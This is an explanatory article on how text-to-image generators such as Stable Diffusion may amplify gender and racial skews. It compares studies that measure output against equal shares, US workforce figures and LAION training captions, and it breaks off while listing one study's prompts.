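# How image generators amplify social biases in their training data

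## What it means for a model to exceed its training data

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on very large numbers of captioned images, mostly collected from the web. Stable Diffusion, a widely studied generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. Pictures of engineers in that collection show mostly men, and a model trained on them will draw mostly men too.

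Bias amplification occurs when the imbalance between groups is larger in a model's output than in some baseline. In the plain sense of the term, the baseline is the training data, and a study that uses any other baseline needs to name it. A model trained only to imitate data would be expected to copy a skew in that data, so it is surprising when the model adds to the skew.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

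Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it makes an image by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind it. Training works on one image and its caption at a time. A compression network shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The training program picks a noise level at random and adds that much random noise to the latent. Meanwhile a text encoder turns the caption into numbers. In Stable Diffusion this encoder comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts go together. The main network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

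L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy latent, t the noise level, τ(y) the encoded caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction of ε. Training adjusts the network to make L small over the whole collection.

To generate a picture, the program reverses this process. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate which part is noise given the prompt, removes a little of that noise, and repeats these steps 25 to 1,000 times. The compression network then expands the result to a full image. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

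Nothing in the loss mentions gender or race, yet a perfect fit would get the group shares right. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, give the mathematics for data that mix two groups, with a share γ in group 1 and 1 − γ in group 0. Adding noise to every image leaves the shares as they were. At each noise level the network in effect learns the score, the direction in which a noisy image x becomes more probable (the predicted noise, rescaled). For a mixture the score is a weighted average of the two groups' own scores:

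s(x) = w₀(x)·s₀(x) + w₁(x)·s₁(x), with w₁(x) = γ·p₁(x) / p(x)

The weight w₁, which depends on γ, is the probability that the noisy image x came from group 1. Reversing the noise with the exact score produces images with the same distribution as the training data. If 67% of the training images with a certain caption show women, 67% of the images generated for that caption will show women.

When the score is exact, the paths from many starts split between the groups in the proportion γ, and the averaging in that formula causes neither blends nor a drift to the majority. The average only sets the direction of one small step. After the step, the image looks slightly more like one group, the weights shift accordingly, and the path eventually settles on a single group. The random noise determines which one.

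Training also discourages a model from leaving out minorities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the general aim of generative modelling as learning a distribution close to that of the data. The standard measure of closeness, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to some kind of image that the data contain. Diffusion training uses a tractable objective related to minimising this divergence, so a model that dropped female engineers would be penalised.

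No real model fits its training data perfectly, and with a finite training set a perfect fit would be undesirable. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with zero training loss would reproduce its training images. The researchers trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of celebrities. The networks produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. They began copying later, at a time that grew in proportion to the number of images. A useful generator has therefore either stopped training between these two points or is too small to memorise its data. It learns a smoothed approximation of the data, so the shares of different groups in its output can differ from those in the training set.

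How much room depends on where the information about shares sits. When two groups look very different, an almost clean image plainly belongs to one of them, and the score around it is nearly the same whether γ is 0.5 or 0.8. Only at intermediate noise levels, where the groups blur into each other, does γ change the score much. Dennehy and colleagues turn this into a bound. They define a sensitivity index as the smallest ratio of the loss to the squared error in the share, so that

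(error in share)² ≤ loss / index

With a loss of 0.001, the share could be off by as much as 10 percentage points (pp) if the index is 0.1, but by at most 1 pp if the index is 10. They also found that a poor choice of noise schedule, the rule for how much noise each level gets, lowers the index and can leave one group over-represented. But the bound only limits the size of the error and doesn't explain why the error would keep favoring the majority. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) ask why models that learn to fit their data would intensify its biases.

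### The cooking example and why it does not carry over

The idea that models amplify bias predates today's image generators and comes from image recognition. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that labels the activity in a photograph, who is doing it, and what they are doing it with. The paper defined the bias of an activity as a share, for example the number of cooking images with a woman as the cook divided by the number with a woman or a man. In the training images, 33% of the cooks were men and 67% were women, which the paper describes as a disparity of just over 33%. On new photographs, the trained system labeled the cook as a man 16% of the time and as a woman 84% of the time, a disparity of 68%.

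Cooking was a striking case. The average amplification was 5 percentage points across all 212 activities, and about 7 points for activities that already leaned more than 70% one way. A second system, which recognised objects in the COCO photo collection, amplified bias by an average of 3.6 points.

In an extreme case, a system must name the cook's gender in a thousand photographs so dim that only the pan is visible. It will be right most often if it answers "woman" every time, since that answer is correct 67% of the time. Its output is then 100% women. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to always predict the majority label. But clear photographs provide evidence of the cook's gender, so real systems land somewhere between the training share and 100%, as the 84% does.

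There is good evidence that the best-guess rule caused most of the amplification. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the released COCO predictions and found that the system had answered "man" for 75.6% of the images, when 71.2% showed men. When they moved the cut-off between the two answers so that the predicted share matched the real one, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The far more elaborate correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification had only lowered it to 0.021.

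A classifier has to choose the most probable label, but a diffusion model draws each picture at random from the range it has learned. A thousand prompts for a person cooking should therefore yield about 670 women, matching the share in the training data. To apply the classifier explanation to a generator, we need to identify something that makes it favour the most probable result. One candidate is guidance, a setting that pushes images harder toward the prompt. The training loss is a much less likely cause. In a recent survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) claim that the image network often exaggerates the skews in its data in order to minimise its training objective. But a diffusion model's loss is lowest when the shares in its output match those in its data, so minimising it should discourage exaggeration.

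### More skewed than what?

"Amplification" is a comparison, and researchers have compared generated images with four different things.

| Baseline | Share used for comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% each, for two groups | Does the model show both groups equally often? |
| Population | The group's share among people who hold the job, usually from US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures | Do the pictures match the real workforce? |
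| Whole dataset | The group's share among all training images whose captions mention the job | Is the output more skewed than the training material on that job? |
| Matched captions | The group's share among only those training images whose captions resemble the prompt | Is the output more skewed than what the model saw for texts like this one? |

Whether to compare a generator's output with equal shares or with population figures depends on what one wants from the generator. Smith and colleagues treat the two as separate ideals of fairness, demographic parity and proportional representation, and a model can meet one while missing the other badly. Neither comparison can show how the model changed the proportions in its training data. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in some trade but appear in only 10% of both the training images and the generated images of it. The model seems to amplify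 the bias when its output is compared with the population, but it has only reproduced the skew already in its training images.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) warn about this confusion in *How I Met Your Bias*. Some of the work usually cited for amplification in Stable Diffusion compared its images with real-world statistics. That comparison cannot show whether the model exaggerates the bias in its training data or copies it. The difference matters in practice because it determines whether to look for a remedy in the model's training and sampling or in the selection of its data. Seshadri and colleagues likewise write that training-data and real-world baselines "answer fundamentally different questions".

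The last two rows of the table both concern the training data, and two are needed because of the loss function above. A diffusion model learns which images go with which caption, so a perfect one would reproduce the shares caption by caption. An image with the caption "female engineer inspecting a turbine" counts toward the share of women among all engineer images, but it has much less effect on what the model learns to generate for the bare prompt "a photo of an engineer". If captions mention gender more often for women than for men, the images with bare captions will contain a smaller share of women than the whole dataset, and a model that copies them faithfully will appear to amplify the bias. The matched baseline is therefore a fairer test of whether the model itself adds any bias, though it requires a judgement about which captions count as similar. The whole-dataset figure is still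 the right one for measuring how the output differs from the bulk of the material on a subject.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to amplify or reduce bias. Wang and Russakovsky showed this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They had it supply pronouns for sentences about occupations and scored the same answers against several baselines. The amplification was +0.137 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", and +0.037 relative to how often occupations and pronouns occur together in Wikipedia, which is part of the underlying model's training text. Relative to US labour force figures, it was −0.125, a reduction.

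### Putting a number on it

For two groups, the usual measure in studies of image generators is the one that Seshadri and colleagues adapted from Zhao and colleagues:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women among the images generated for a prompt, and T is the percentage among the training images chosen as the baseline. A is G's distance from 50% minus T's distance from 50%, so it is positive when the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. For engineers, Seshadri and colleagues give G = 10 and T = 25 when they count every caption that mentions the job. The generated images are 40 percentage points from an even split and the training images are 25, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 pp. A would also be 15 pp for a job with 75% women in the training images and 90% in the generated images.

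Because A uses absolute values, it is zero when a job moves from 40% women in the data to 60% in the output, even though the share has changed by 20 points. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations whose majority switches in this way. A job with 3% women in the training images can only lose another 3 points, so the jobs with the most extreme data have the least room to show amplification. A generator also scores zero if both its training data and its output show 10% women, so a score of zero doesn't mean the output is fair.

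Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure corrects several faults in the 2017 original. One is that the original uses an even split between men and women as its dividing line. In COCO, men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the 2017 measure counts the oven as a male object. But men make up 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens appear with women more often than expected by chance. The trained system exaggerated that link to women, and the 2017 measure recorded the change as a 0.10 reduction in bias. The directional measure instead bases the sign of the bias on whether the group and the object occur together more often than they would if they were independent, P(group and object) > P(group) × P(object). It also counts negative associations, which the original left out and which matter when there are more than two groups.

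The other repair, which gives the measure its name, is to separate the two directions in which a system that predicts both gender and objects can go wrong. The person's gender can affect its prediction of the object, or the object can affect its prediction of gender. In the 2017 results, the proportion of keyboards pictured with men seemed to rise from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two effects and found that the system actually under-reported keyboards in pictures of men. But when a keyboard was present, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time, compared with a true figure of 70%. The fault lay with the gender predictor, so work on the object detector would have been wasted.

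In text-to-image generation, the prompt fixes the occupation and the model supplies the person, so only the path from occupation to gender remains. Base rates still matter. If a training set has 25% women overall and 40% women among its pictures of teachers, a model that draws 48% women for "teacher" has strengthened the link between women and teaching, yet A = 2 − 10 = −8 pp, a reduction. The pictures did become more balanced, which is what A measures, but A does not measure the association between gender and occupation.

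Amplification also depends partly on chance. Wang and Russakovsky found that models with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in amplification merely because their training began from different random numbers. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave no error bars. Repeating the training takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a generator the size of Stable Diffusion. A study that draws thousands of images from one trained model measures that model's shares precisely but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out.

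### Labelling the people in the pictures

All of these numbers depend on a person or, more often, another model labeling what each picture shows. Seshadri and colleagues first ran a face detector and kept images with exactly one face. They then used CLIP to label each face as male or female, and kept only labels with a CLIP probability of at least 0.9. Roos and colleagues also kept only pictures with one clear face. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to answer yes or no to whether the person was male.

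Labelling errors do not cancel out. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the relation between the true share of a group, p, and the share that a classifier will report on average:

reported share = p·α₀ + (1 − p)·(1 − α₁)

where α₀ is the classifier's accuracy on members of the group and α₁ its accuracy on everyone else. Suppose it mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women. Then a true 10% of women reads as 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. There are so many more men that their errors outweigh the women's. A true 25% reads as 27.5%. The gap between generated and training images shrinks from 15 pp to 13.5 pp.

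Equal error rates pull every measured share toward 50%, and any classifier that is equally accurate on both sets of images multiplies the gap by α₀ + α₁ − 1, here 0.9. If a study finds amplification with such a classifier, the true figure would be somewhat larger. But if accuracy differs between the sets, the measured gap can also be too large. Generated portraits tend to be clean and frontal while web photographs are more varied, so a classifier might well make its 5% errors only on the training images. The measured shares are then 10% and 27.5%, and the gap grows to 17.5 pp. If the errors occur only on the generated images, the gap falls to 11 pp.

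Teo and colleagues tested real classifiers on images that human workers had labelled by hand. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still misjudged the gender share in one face generator's output by 4.98% in relative terms, enough to turn 60% into 57% or 63%. CLIP was off by up to 9.14% on Stable Diffusion's images, depending on the prompt. Some published methods for making generators fairer had reported smaller improvements than that. Teo and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy separately and corrected for it, which cut the two errors to 0.62% and 0.05%. In the example above, (14 − 5) / 0.9 gives back the true 10%. The correction is only as good as the accuracy figures used, which for CLIP came from a set of celebrity photographs.

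Discarding unclear pictures can itself change the measured share of women. Suppose a training set holds 250 women and 750 men, and the filter removes 20% of the women's pictures and 10% of the men's, perhaps because more of the women appear in groups or in profile. That leaves 200 women and 675 men, so the share of women falls from 25% to 22.9%. This removes about 2 percentage points of the gap between the training set and the generated images before they are compared. A probability cut-off is also likely to remove people whose appearance does not fit either label neatly, which makes both sets look more sharply divided into men and women than they were.

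The labels are crude because almost every study of amplification sorts people into two genders by appearance. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out non-binary people, but argue that inferring a non-binary identity from a face would risk misrepresenting them. The label given to a person in a photograph may also differ from how that person identifies. A generated face belongs to no one, so researchers can measure only its perceived gender.

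Perceived race is even harder to measure. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) examines four face datasets that use the same category names (East Asian, South Asian, White and Black) but differ in which faces they put in each category. How an annotator assigns race to a face depends substantially on the annotator's own background, and annotators disagree more about some faces than others. Each dataset also uses tens of thousands of faces to represent populations of a billion or more people, and the datasets may sample different parts of those populations. A classifier trained on one dataset learns that dataset's version of the categories. Two studies using classifiers trained on different datasets can therefore report different racial shares for the same generated pictures, even if both count correctly.

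## Image generators compared with the real population

Two research papers and a news investigation, published between late 2022 and the end of 2023, made it widely known that image generators exaggerate stereotypes. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their figures are of historical interest, but researchers still commonly use their method. They generate pictures of people at work, count the women or the white people, and compare the count with US workforce figures, usually from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

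### Three early studies

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by an occupation, and generated 100 images for each of ten occupations. They used CLIP, the model from which Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder, to label the faces by gender and race. CLIP converted photographs of real people who had stated their own gender and race into lists of numbers, and the researchers averaged the lists for each group. Each generated face got the label of the group whose average was closest to its own list. Of the generated software developers, 99% were labeled white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were labeled as women.

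This labelling method has no "unclear" option, so a face that falls between two groups still counts fully toward one of them. The researchers also chose some of the occupations for their known imbalances because, they wrote, they wanted to highlight striking cases. Their figures therefore show how large the skew could be in 2022, but are a poor guide to the skew for a typical job.

In one of Bianchi and colleagues' results, the model reversed a real difference instead of amplifying it. In the US workforce, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model drew mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. The researchers connect this reversal with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

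The paper has no percentages for DALL-E, OpenAI's generator. The researchers picked examples from the first page of results for each prompt. Pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both genders, which the researchers credited to safeguards OpenAI had added, but they found other stereotypes. Houses looked more worn when an African man stood beside them than when an American man did, and the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else.

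For *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues analysed over 96,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, generated from prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a" plus one of 146 professions. They had a captioning model describe each image and counted the gendered words. They declined to assign a gender or race to any face, because an invented person has neither. Averaged across the professions on their list, women hold 47% of jobs, according to the BLS. Among captions with a gendered word, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2.

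Their second method compared the pictures of professions with 2,040 reference images, generated from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity. They sorted the reference images into 24 clusters of similar-looking images, then checked which cluster each picture of a profession fell into. The table gives the percentage that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". The professions are ranked by their real share of women and split into fifths.

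| Professions | US workforce, % women | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly showed too few women in the professions between the most male and the most female. Its pictures of the most male professions roughly matched the workforce. It did not exaggerate every imbalance, since its pictures of the most female professions were slightly less female than the workforce, and those of the fourth group were closer to an even split. The exact levels should be treated with some caution because a cluster is a region of similar-looking pictures, and some women will have fallen outside the "woman" clusters.

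DALL-E 2 did worst in this comparison, although Bianchi and colleagues had found its pictures of occupations fairly diverse. The two teams used it at different times, and Luccioni and colleagues counted images while Bianchi and colleagues looked at examples. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not know what filters or prompt changes OpenAI applied.

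Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* brought the claim to a general audience in June 2023. The reporters Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass had Stable Diffusion make 300 images for each of 14 jobs, seven well paid and seven badly paid, and for each of three terms related to crime, 5,100 in all. A team of reporters labelled the gender of every person by eye, because automatic tools often mistake women of colour for men. For skin tone, they averaged the colour of the facial skin in each picture and assigned it to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use.

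About 3% of the judges in the pictures were women, compared with 34% of real US judges. By the measure A from the previous section, the pictures amplified the imbalance in the population by 47 − 16 = 31 pp. Of the fast-food workers in the pictures, 70% had darker skin, while 70% of real fast-food workers in the US are white. This comparison is only approximate because, as Bloomberg acknowledged, skin tone and race are different things. If darker skin corresponded exactly to "not white", the share would have gone from 30% in the workforce to 70% in the pictures. Both are 20 percentage points from an even split, so the pictures would be no more imbalanced than the workforce (A = 0), even though they badly misrepresent who works in fast food.

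Later coverage of these findings tended to omit what the generated images had been compared with. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes*, relayed the conclusions of Bianchi and colleagues within days, and Stanford HAI told policymakers in a brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), that generators "perpetuate and even exacerbate" stereotypes. Marketplace introduced its radio interview with the Bloomberg reporters, *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), by first blaming biased data from the internet and then adding that AI "isn't just replicating bias, but amplifying it". A listener would naturally conclude that the model was more biased than its data, which Bloomberg had not tested. It had compared the pictures with the workforce and never counted the training images. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told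 Bloomberg that the biases of AI models are representative of their datasets, and Bloomberg's figures don't contradict that.

### Larger tests on newer models

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) made the workforce comparison with five models, namely Flux, its faster version Flux-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Medium, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The prompts covered all 575 occupations on the BLS list, which left little room for hand-picked cases, as well as everyday activities, places and objects. Each prompt had five wordings, such as "a person working as...", with 40 images per wording. One program cropped the image around each person so that the background could not influence a second model, which labelled the person female, male or unclear. The second model made one mistake on 229 photographs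 that human annotators had already labelled. The researchers discarded pictures without a person of clear gender and pictures with both men and women, which left about 2.3 million of 3.2 million images.

The BLS gives the percentage of women for 365 of the occupations. For each of these the researchers computed a simple difference:

Δ = share of women in the US workforce − share of women in the generated images

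If women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 25% of the model's pictures of it, Δ is 0.15. A positive Δ means that women's share of the pictures is smaller than their share of the jobs. Δ tended to be positive for all five models.

They then split the occupations by which gender holds the majority in reality, and checked whether that majority grew in the pictures (amplified) or shrank (reduced). They report the results as percentages of all 365 occupations. Converted into percentages of the 187 male-majority and 178 female-majority occupations, the results are:

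| Model | Male-majority occupations amplified | Female-majority occupations amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The rest of each group counts as reduced. Girrbach and colleagues write that all three Stable Diffusion models reduced the female majority more often than they amplified it, but by their own numbers, 3.5 Large amplified it slightly more often than it reduced it.

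These percentages record only the direction of a change, so a job that moves by half a point counts as much as one that moves by forty. The label "reduced" can also mislead. If women make up 60% of an occupation's workforce but only 10% of the people in its pictures, the occupation counts as reduced because its female majority has shrunk, even though the pictures are 40 points from an even split and the workforce is only 10 points from one. Some of the reductions in the right-hand column may be jobs where most workers are women but the pictures show mostly men.

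The models tend to overrepresent men. They also drew mostly men for prompts that mentioned only a place, such as a parking or storage area. One exception is "dentist", for which three of the five models drew at least 70% women, although only about 40% of US dentists are women. Guidance may be part of the reason male majorities grow more reliably than female ones.

Commercial image generators also depart from real workforce proportions. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial systems with 75 prompts and one image per prompt. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the images. Men were overrepresented in all three groups of professions tested. They appeared in 93.0% of images of stereotypically male professions, compared with 81.1% of the US workforce in those jobs. The figures were 68.3%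 and 49.8% for professions with no strong stereotype, and 22.5% and 17.0% for stereotypically female professions. The paper concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but the images of stereotypically female professions were slightly less stereotyped than the actual workforce.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), the most recent test, compares four versions of Stable Diffusion using 8,000 images of 20 occupations. The share of women in the images was below the BLS figure by an average of 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in 3 Medium. The gap did not shrink steadily with newer versions, and it was largest in SDXL, one of the most widely adopted.

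The sizes of these gaps are open to doubt, particularly for jobs held mostly by women. Gupta and Brown report that men made up between 71% and 80% of the social workers generated by the three older versions. Bloomberg's reporters, who labelled images by eye, had found that women with darker skin alone made up most of Stable Diffusion's social workers. Girrbach and colleagues found about 90% women for a group of social-work jobs in five newer models. The versions and prompts differ, but labelling errors are also a likely cause of the disagreement. Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace, an automatic face classifier, and one of them checked it by hand on only 50 images. Social workers also had the lowest share of white faces of any occupation in their study, so Bloomberg's warning about automatic tools applies most to them. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the gaps themselves,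 provided that DeepFace makes similar errors on each version's images.

### Nine languages and an even split

A widely reported study from the technical universities of Darmstadt and Munich used a different baseline. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, tested five generators that accept prompts in several languages. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, had native speakers check the translations from English into eight other languages, and generated more than 1.8 million portraits. An automatic classifier labelled the perceived gender. For each prompt they took the share of one gender, P, and measured its distance from one half:

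MAD = average over all prompts of |P − 0.5|

The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is 0 if every prompt gives an even split of men and women, and 0.5 if every prompt gives only men or only women. With 100 images per prompt, a model that assigned gender by coin flip would score about 0.04. All five models scored well above that in the languages they had learned.

The paper's title includes the word "magnifies", and the universities' press release, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (TU Darmstadt, 2025), repeats the claim. But the score measures distance from an even split, which cannot show that a model has magnified a bias in its data or in society. Women make up 87% of US registered nurses, so a model that drew 87% women for "nurse" would match the real population and still score 0.37 on that prompt. A low score doesn't prove that a model is fair either. In languages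 that a model could barely process, the scores fell close to chance because the pictures were almost random.

The study's main contribution is its comparison between languages. One model, MultiFusion, was considerably more skewed in Spanish than in French, though both languages give job titles a masculine and a feminine form. With the same starting noise, the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor" produced nearly identical portraits except for the person's apparent gender. The image network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model handles the two words, not from the gender makeup of the workforce.

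Friedrich and colleagues chose the even split because, they write, "a universal reference distribution is undefined" for a general-purpose model with users all over the world.

### A faithful copy that looks amplified

A gap between generated pictures and the workforce may come from the pictures on the web, from the model, or from both. Suppose a country has 1,000 canal inspectors, of whom 400 are women. The web has 10,000 captioned photographs of canal inspectors, of which 2,500 show women. A generator learns from these photographs and exactly reproduces their share of women, so 250 of every 1,000 inspectors it draws are women.

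If a group makes up 40% of the workforce but 25% of the generated images, the images are 15 percentage points further from an even split than the workforce is (A = |25 − 50| − |40 − 50| = 15), which looks like substantial amplification. But if the training pictures are also 25 points from an even split, amplification measured against them is zero (A = 25 − 25 = 0).

The gap always splits into two parts:

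output − workforce = (output − training pictures) + (training pictures − workforce)

Only the first part is the model's doing. The same total can come from very different combinations:

| Women in the workforce | Women in the training pictures | Women in the output | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 25% | None |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | Removes 15 points |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | Removes 7 points |
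| 40% | 15% | 25% | Adds 10 points |

A researcher who has only the workforce figure and the generated images gets the same two numbers, 40 and 25, in every row. In the last row, the model has corrected part of the skew in its training data, but a researcher comparing its images with the population would still report that it amplifies bias.

The middle column is likely to differ from the first. The BLS counts workers, but a web collection may contain thousands of pictures of one famous judge. Stock photographs show hired models in staged scenes. Old photographs also stay online after the makeup of a profession has changed, and women's representation in most US industries has risen considerably over time.

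Training images can show a larger share of women than the workforce has. For engineers, Gupta and Brown cite BLS figures in which women make up 16% of the workforce, while Seshadri and colleagues counted 25% women in the training images and 10% in the output. The output is 6 percentage points below the workforce but 15 below the training data, so a comparison with the workforce here understates how much the model amplified the bias.

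Even careful work can miss the difference between amplifying bias relative to the real population and amplifying it relative to the training data. Girrbach and colleagues call the polarised results for occupations a "clear bias amplification" compared with the workforce. They cite Seshadri and colleagues as having found the same, but that study compared generated images with training images.

### American figures for a global collection

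The training pictures come from websites all over the world, while the workforce figures describe only the United States. Bianchi and colleagues defended this comparison, arguing that people in the United States had assembled the training dataset and that models of this kind reproduce American norms. Bloomberg also defended it, pointing out that the US hosts more than half of the world's secure internet servers and that most captions in the training database are in English.

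These are reasons to expect many American pictures, but they don't establish how many. A server in Virginia can hold photographs of nurses in Manila, and people write English captions in Lagos and Delhi as well as in Chicago. If the pictures come from a mixture of countries, the proper comparison is the workforce of that mixture, which nobody has measured.

Contreras compared the study's results with both US and global labour figures, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters. The global workforce is a little more male in all three groups of professions, and using it instead of the US workforce shrinks each gap by about 3 points. The gap falls from 11.9 to 8.5 points for male-dominated professions and from 18.5 to 15.5 for those without a strong stereotype. The finding still holds on average. The labour figures are rough, since Contreras took the median of figures looked up by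 four language models, and an average over 25 professions can hide large differences between countries in any one of them.

Even within one country, the right figure may be unclear, because prompts don't follow the categories of a labour survey. Gupta and Brown asked for a "cleaner", but the BLS separates janitors, about 29% of whom are women, from housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a blended figure of 46%. The models drew 8–20% women, so the shortfall is at least 9 points against the janitor figure and at least 69 against the housekeeping figure. "Scientist" has the same problem, since the BLS category behind their figure of 48% includes physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are women. The models drew 1–18% women as scientists, which is below both figures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which kind of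 scientist the prompt is supposed to mean.

### Why the population baseline still has a use

The best argument for comparing generated images with the real population is that people see the output and not the training set. If 3 in 100 generated judges are women, a pupil looking at them gets the same impression whether the model introduced the skew or copied it. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotypical images, real or fake, predicts discrimination and hostility toward the people stereotyped. Heather Hiles, who chairs Black Girls Code, told Bloomberg, "People learn from seeing or not seeing themselves that maybe they don't belong."

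This is a practical concern because people generate so many images. By mid-2023, users of the design service Canva had generated 114 million with a tool built on Stable Diffusion. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports on 320,000 images from SDXL, 10,000 for each of 32 professions. Men made up 90% of the pictures in 16 of the professions, including doctor and professor, so an illustrator who takes the first usable result for one of these will nearly always publish a picture of a man.

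Population figures are also useful when a company keeps its training set secret. Outsiders cannot count the women in the training set, but anyone who can use the service can generate a few hundred pictures and compare the share of women in them with public statistics.

For these purposes the argument is sound, though it leaves open whether the remedy lies in the data or in the model.

The workforce is also a debatable standard for judging harm. Women make up 4% of US automotive mechanics, so a girl looking at 100 pictures of mechanics from a generator that matched the workforce would still see 96 men. Anyone who objects to that wants a standard closer to the even split that Friedrich and colleagues used.

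## Stable Diffusion compared with its own training captions

In 2023, when LAION-5B was still public, two groups compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training images. Both found that the generated images were more skewed, and one showed that much of the gap comes from how people write captions.

### A search by picture

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, proposed a way to steer Stable Diffusion toward an even mix of men and women. Before testing it, they compared the model's skews with those in LAION. They used CLIP to score how well each image in the English part of LAION-5B matched the phrase "A photo of the face of a" followed by one of about 150 occupations, and kept the 1.83 million images that scored above 0.27. They then generated 250 images per occupation by giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same phrase as a prompt, and used the FairFace classifier to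 label perceived gender in both sets.

An occupation counted as "reflected" if its gender skew in the generated images was within 4 percentage points of its skew in LAION. By that rule, Stable Diffusion amplified the imbalance for 56% of the occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Men were the majority in LAION for 86 occupations and women for 64, and in both groups the median occupation was further from an even split in the generated images than in LAION. Coaches were about as skewed in the output as in LAION, designers were less skewed, and teachers were split almost evenly in LAION but not in the output.

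A sample of 250 images is small for a 4-point rule. If a model drew women 25% of the time for some job, chance could easily move the measured share by 5 points, so some of the "amplified" and "reduced" jobs probably belong in the middle category. But chance should move roughly as many skewed jobs toward an even split as away from it, so it would not produce 56% on one side and 22% on the other.

The method of finding the training images is a bigger problem. CLIP has gender associations of its own, which may affect what it returns for "engineer". Friedrich and colleagues acknowledged this and set the threshold low so that the search would also pick up images of the less represented gender. The search also ignored the captions. A photograph of a woman in a hard hat could count as a picture of an engineer even if its caption only said "Maria at the plant", in which case the model was never trained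 on it with the word "engineer".

### A search by caption

Seshadri and colleagues searched the captions instead. They chose 62 occupations, from mostly male ones in LAION, such as CEO, to mostly female ones, such as dietitian. For each occupation they drew a random sample of 500 training images whose captions contained its name. They then generated images with four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]"
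- "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling"
- "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work"

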